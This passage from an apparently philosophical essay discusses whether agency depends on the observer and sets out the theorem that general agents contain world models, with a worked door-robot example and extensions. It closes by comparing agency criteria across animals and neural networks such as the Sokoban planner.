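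*Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility* (Christensen, 2008) suggests another replacement, which is to define cognition by what an animal's internal models do. According to the paper, researchers often define cognition as behaviour that associative learning cannot explain, but do not agree on what kind of processing marks its beginning. Under that definition, the jays' behaviour in experiments stops counting as cognition when someone builds an associative model that explains it, although nothing about the birds has changed. A definition based on internal models would avoid this problem.

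Even so, a sharp line between animals that plan and animals that don't would not by itself show that agency starts with planning. Sterelny aimed to explain how human agency evolved, and an important step in that process need not be the first appearance of agency.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that no threshold of agency exists independently of an observer's choices. They hold that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior decisions about what to count. They support this by examining each of the four conditions.

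We first have to decide what counts as part of the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same choice arises with the chess engine Leela. The whole engine searches, because it includes a search program, but researchers have not shown that its neural network searches on its own.

For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models. The variables a researcher includes in the model can affect whether the method finds an agent.

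Goals are even harder to identify from behaviour. We can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° as having the goal of 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises formally in reinforcement learning, where a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour because no action is better than any other.

Whether the Sokoban network is adaptive depends on whether adaptivity requires a lasting change in policy or only a different response to a new level. The network's connections stay the same after training, so it meets only the weaker requirement.

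These examples make a good case that "Is it an agent?" has no answer until we say what we mean by "agent", but they don't show that every frame is equally good. Attributing a goal to a rock adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, whereas attributing the goal of filling targets to the Sokoban network helps us predict what it will do on levels that are new to it. Abel and colleagues themselves mention usefulness as one possible basis for choosing a frame. Dung goes further and holds that attributions of goals pick out patterns of behaviour that exist whether or not anyone interprets them.

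Frame-dependence also does little to weaken the experiments on planning. A researcher must choose whether to study Leela's network or the whole engine, but after that, patching a square has the same effect on the network's choice of move for every observer. Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

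Another way to connect agency with planning is to ask what an agent must know to be competent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a transition model of its environment. Their definition of a world model explicitly excludes models that represent only states, such as Othello-GPT's model of the board.

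The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and observes which state it is in, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is called the depth. It may also have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

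The theorem requires competence but not perfection. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, its policy then determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. For any fixed δ below 1, it approaches zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have accurate information if its competence extends to very long goals. The agent can still make large relative errors about rare events, and might treat something that happens once in 1,000 attempts as impossible.

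### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

The proof gives a procedure for extracting these probabilities by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a robot sometimes gets through a sticking door when it pushes. The true probability is 0.7, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to find it out from the robot's choices. The observer sets the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

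- Step left first, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times.
- Step right first, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times.

The robot returns to the door after every attempt. It can't change how often the door opens, so its first step amounts to a bet on which result is more likely. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k and records only that first step.

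| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7. The published algorithm subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. Each attempt involves two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first step adds another, so the goal has a depth of 21. With δ = 0, the bound is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.145. (The proof derives this bound for the simpler estimate 7/10, which happens to be exactly right here.)

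A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse option whenever that option's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could then first switch to the left at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.55 to 0.75, and the bound rises to about 0.205. With 1,000 attempts instead of ten, the bound for an optimal robot would fall to about 0.014.

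The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal short-sighted agent's policy need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability, because the agent only has to know which action is best, not how good it is. Suppose pushing, pulling and kicking are all equally likely to open the door. Any of them is then optimal, whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choice does not show which it is.

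Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and queried them with goals of various depths. At a maximum depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents planned with an explicit transition model, which the procedure had no access to, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour but does not show that a model-free learner would acquire one.

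### Relaxing the assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot always tell which state they are in, provided that δ is below 0.5. The original procedure offers the agent a very large number of possible sequences at once. For example, seven successes in ten attempts can occur in 120 different orders. Cifuentes shows that offering a deterministic agent only two sequences can be enough, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

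*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a limit on how general an imperfect agent can be. It considers deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some depth at which it fails to meet the required standard on at least one goal. An observer therefore can't make the estimates arbitrarily accurate just by setting ever longer goals, because the agent will eventually stop satisfying the theorem's assumption.

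Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An agent that buys things online may know exactly what happens when it logs in but have a wrong model of pages it never uses. For an agent that does well on the goals for a given transition, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n plus a term that grows with δ. Testing transitions separately gives a more realistic picture of what capable agents know, and it suggests that having a world model is usually a matter of degree.

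### Containing a model without consulting it

An agent can contain a transition model in this sense without using it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, which is easier to misread as a claim about use.

A robot could instead use a lookup table that stores ten answers for the door, "right" for values of k from 1 to 6 and "left" for values from 7 to 10. An observer would recover the same estimate of 0.65, but the robot would only look up the answer, without calculating a probability or representing itself going through the door. The person or process that produced the table needed information about the door, and the robot's policy now contains that information.

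Cifuentes similarly points out that, after the first step, an agent can achieve the goals in the proof with the highest possible probability by moving at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually reach the door often enough. The only reasoning required is the arithmetic that determines the first step. The goals therefore test whether an agent has information about transitions but do not require it to work out a route.

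The theorem alone does not rule out a lookup table, because its proof uses only about as many either-or goals as there are attempts, and a small table can easily hold the answers to those. The best reply is that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could cover them all. An agent of limited size that handled every goal would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a transition model is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but only about agents that really are general.

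An intervention could settle the question for a particular agent. Suppose a researcher finds the robot's stored estimate for the door and changes it from 0.7 to 0.3, while the real door stays the same. If the robot uses this estimate, it should switch from right to left at k = 3 instead of 7. It should also start to avoid the door on the way to other places when another route is available. Changing a single entry in the lookup table would not produce all these changes. The same reasoning applies to editing one disc in Othello-GPT and checking that several legal moves change together.

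Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to a changed internal model means assuming it already has a causal model. But researchers don't have to assume the result. They can edit the internal model and may find that the behaviour doesn't change, or changes in the wrong way. For example, some chess networks chose moves that were illegal in the board position a probe could decode from their activations.

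### The criteria applied to seven cases

The table below applies four of these criteria. The first column of answers shows whether a system meets the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. The second shows whether it has learned that some actions are valuable for what they make possible later, as Butlin requires of minimal agents. The third shows whether it tries out actions in an inner world, and the fourth shows whether it searches forward with a transition model, which Butlin associates with acting for reasons.

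| System | Pursues norms of its own | Has learned instrumental value | Tries actions in an inner world | Searches forward with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frog snapping at a fly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scrub-jay | Yes | Yes | Possible, not shown | Possible, not shown |
| *Portia* on a detour | Yes | Not shown | Not shown, as the route is in view | Not shown |
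| Othello-GPT | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Leela's policy network | Doubtful | No, if considered alone | Partly, in some positions | Look-ahead, but search not shown |
| Sokoban network (DRC) | Doubtful | Yes | Partly, for the level in view | In a limited sense |

The bacterium clearly meets the first criterion and none of the others, while the Sokoban network does best on the last two and only doubtfully meets the first. If all four criteria were rough measures of a single property, we would expect them to rank the systems more similarly. The mismatch supports Dung's view that agency has several dimensions, although someone who accepts only one of the criteria could dismiss the rest.

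Leela's network is a difficult case for Butlin's account of agency because it looks ahead but learned by imitating the output of a search. The network alone is a supervised learner, so on this account it is not even a minimal agent. The larger system, which includes the search program and the games it plays during training, is at least a minimal agent because it learns from the results of those games. Abel and colleagues could cite this as a case where whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary.

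Dung, following Butlin, does not count behaviour as planning if the animal's knowledge of what leads to what is entirely innate. *Portia* spiders from laboratory colonies chose correct detours on their first attempt, so their method of choosing is probably innate. But even if evolution supplied a rule for tracing paths, each spider still had to look to find out which pole led to the prey. It therefore seems too strict to treat the whole solution as innate.

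The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply directly to any of these systems. Researchers cannot give a jay a sequence of 21 subgoals, and each of the three networks has only one task. So the theorem could not have predicted the transition information in the Sokoban network's connections.

### A network that plans after model-free training

Dung links choosing actions by their represented outcomes with certain forms of model-based learning, and habit with certain forms of model-free learning. This holds for the simple learners in the maze example but not for the Sokoban network, which plans even though it was trained with a model-free method.

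Richens and colleagues cite this network as evidence that model-free agents may plan, but they also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. These claims are compatible because their theorem implies that a general agent must end up with information about transitions, but doesn't require that a model be built in or that the agent be trained to predict the next state.

It is less clear whether the Sokoban network acts for reasons in Butlin's sense. The network represents that a push will move a box along an open route to a target, and this fact counts in favour of the push. But it tends to take the first route that connects. A driver who takes the first workable road on a map, without comparing others, still has a reason for taking it. By that standard, the network acts for a simple kind of reason. It does not meet Dung's more demanding standard, because its representations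 serve only one task and there is no evidence that it can reflect on its plans.

### A planner with a goal from outside

The Sokoban network's designers chose its goal when they decided what to reward. According to Dung, highly autonomous systems develop new goals that no designer intentionally gave them, as cats do when they acquire new preferences. The network develops no such goals, so it scores low on this part of autonomy even if it plans well.

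The origin of a planner's goal seems a poor reason to deny that it is an agent. A jay did not choose to need food, and that goal evolved without anyone intending it. Suppose an accident had produced a second Sokoban network with the same connections as the first. It would form the same plans and make the same moves, although nobody had chosen its goal. The designers' role still matters a great deal when we ask who is responsible for what the original network does.

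Whether a system can pursue a different goal matters more than whether it plans. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that policies optimal for a single reward do not contain full information about the environment. For example, a robot that only has to fetch coffee from the kitchen needs no information about what is in the basement. If its owner then asks for a box from the basement, the robot may do no better than an untrained one, even though it seemed to know the house.

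Researchers could test this by training a Sokoban network that receives its goal as an input, such as a list assigning each box to a target, and then changing the list halfway through a level. If the network immediately used the same representations of walls and boxes to plan new routes, those representations would have the response decoupling that Papineau asks for, even though people would still have chosen all its goals.
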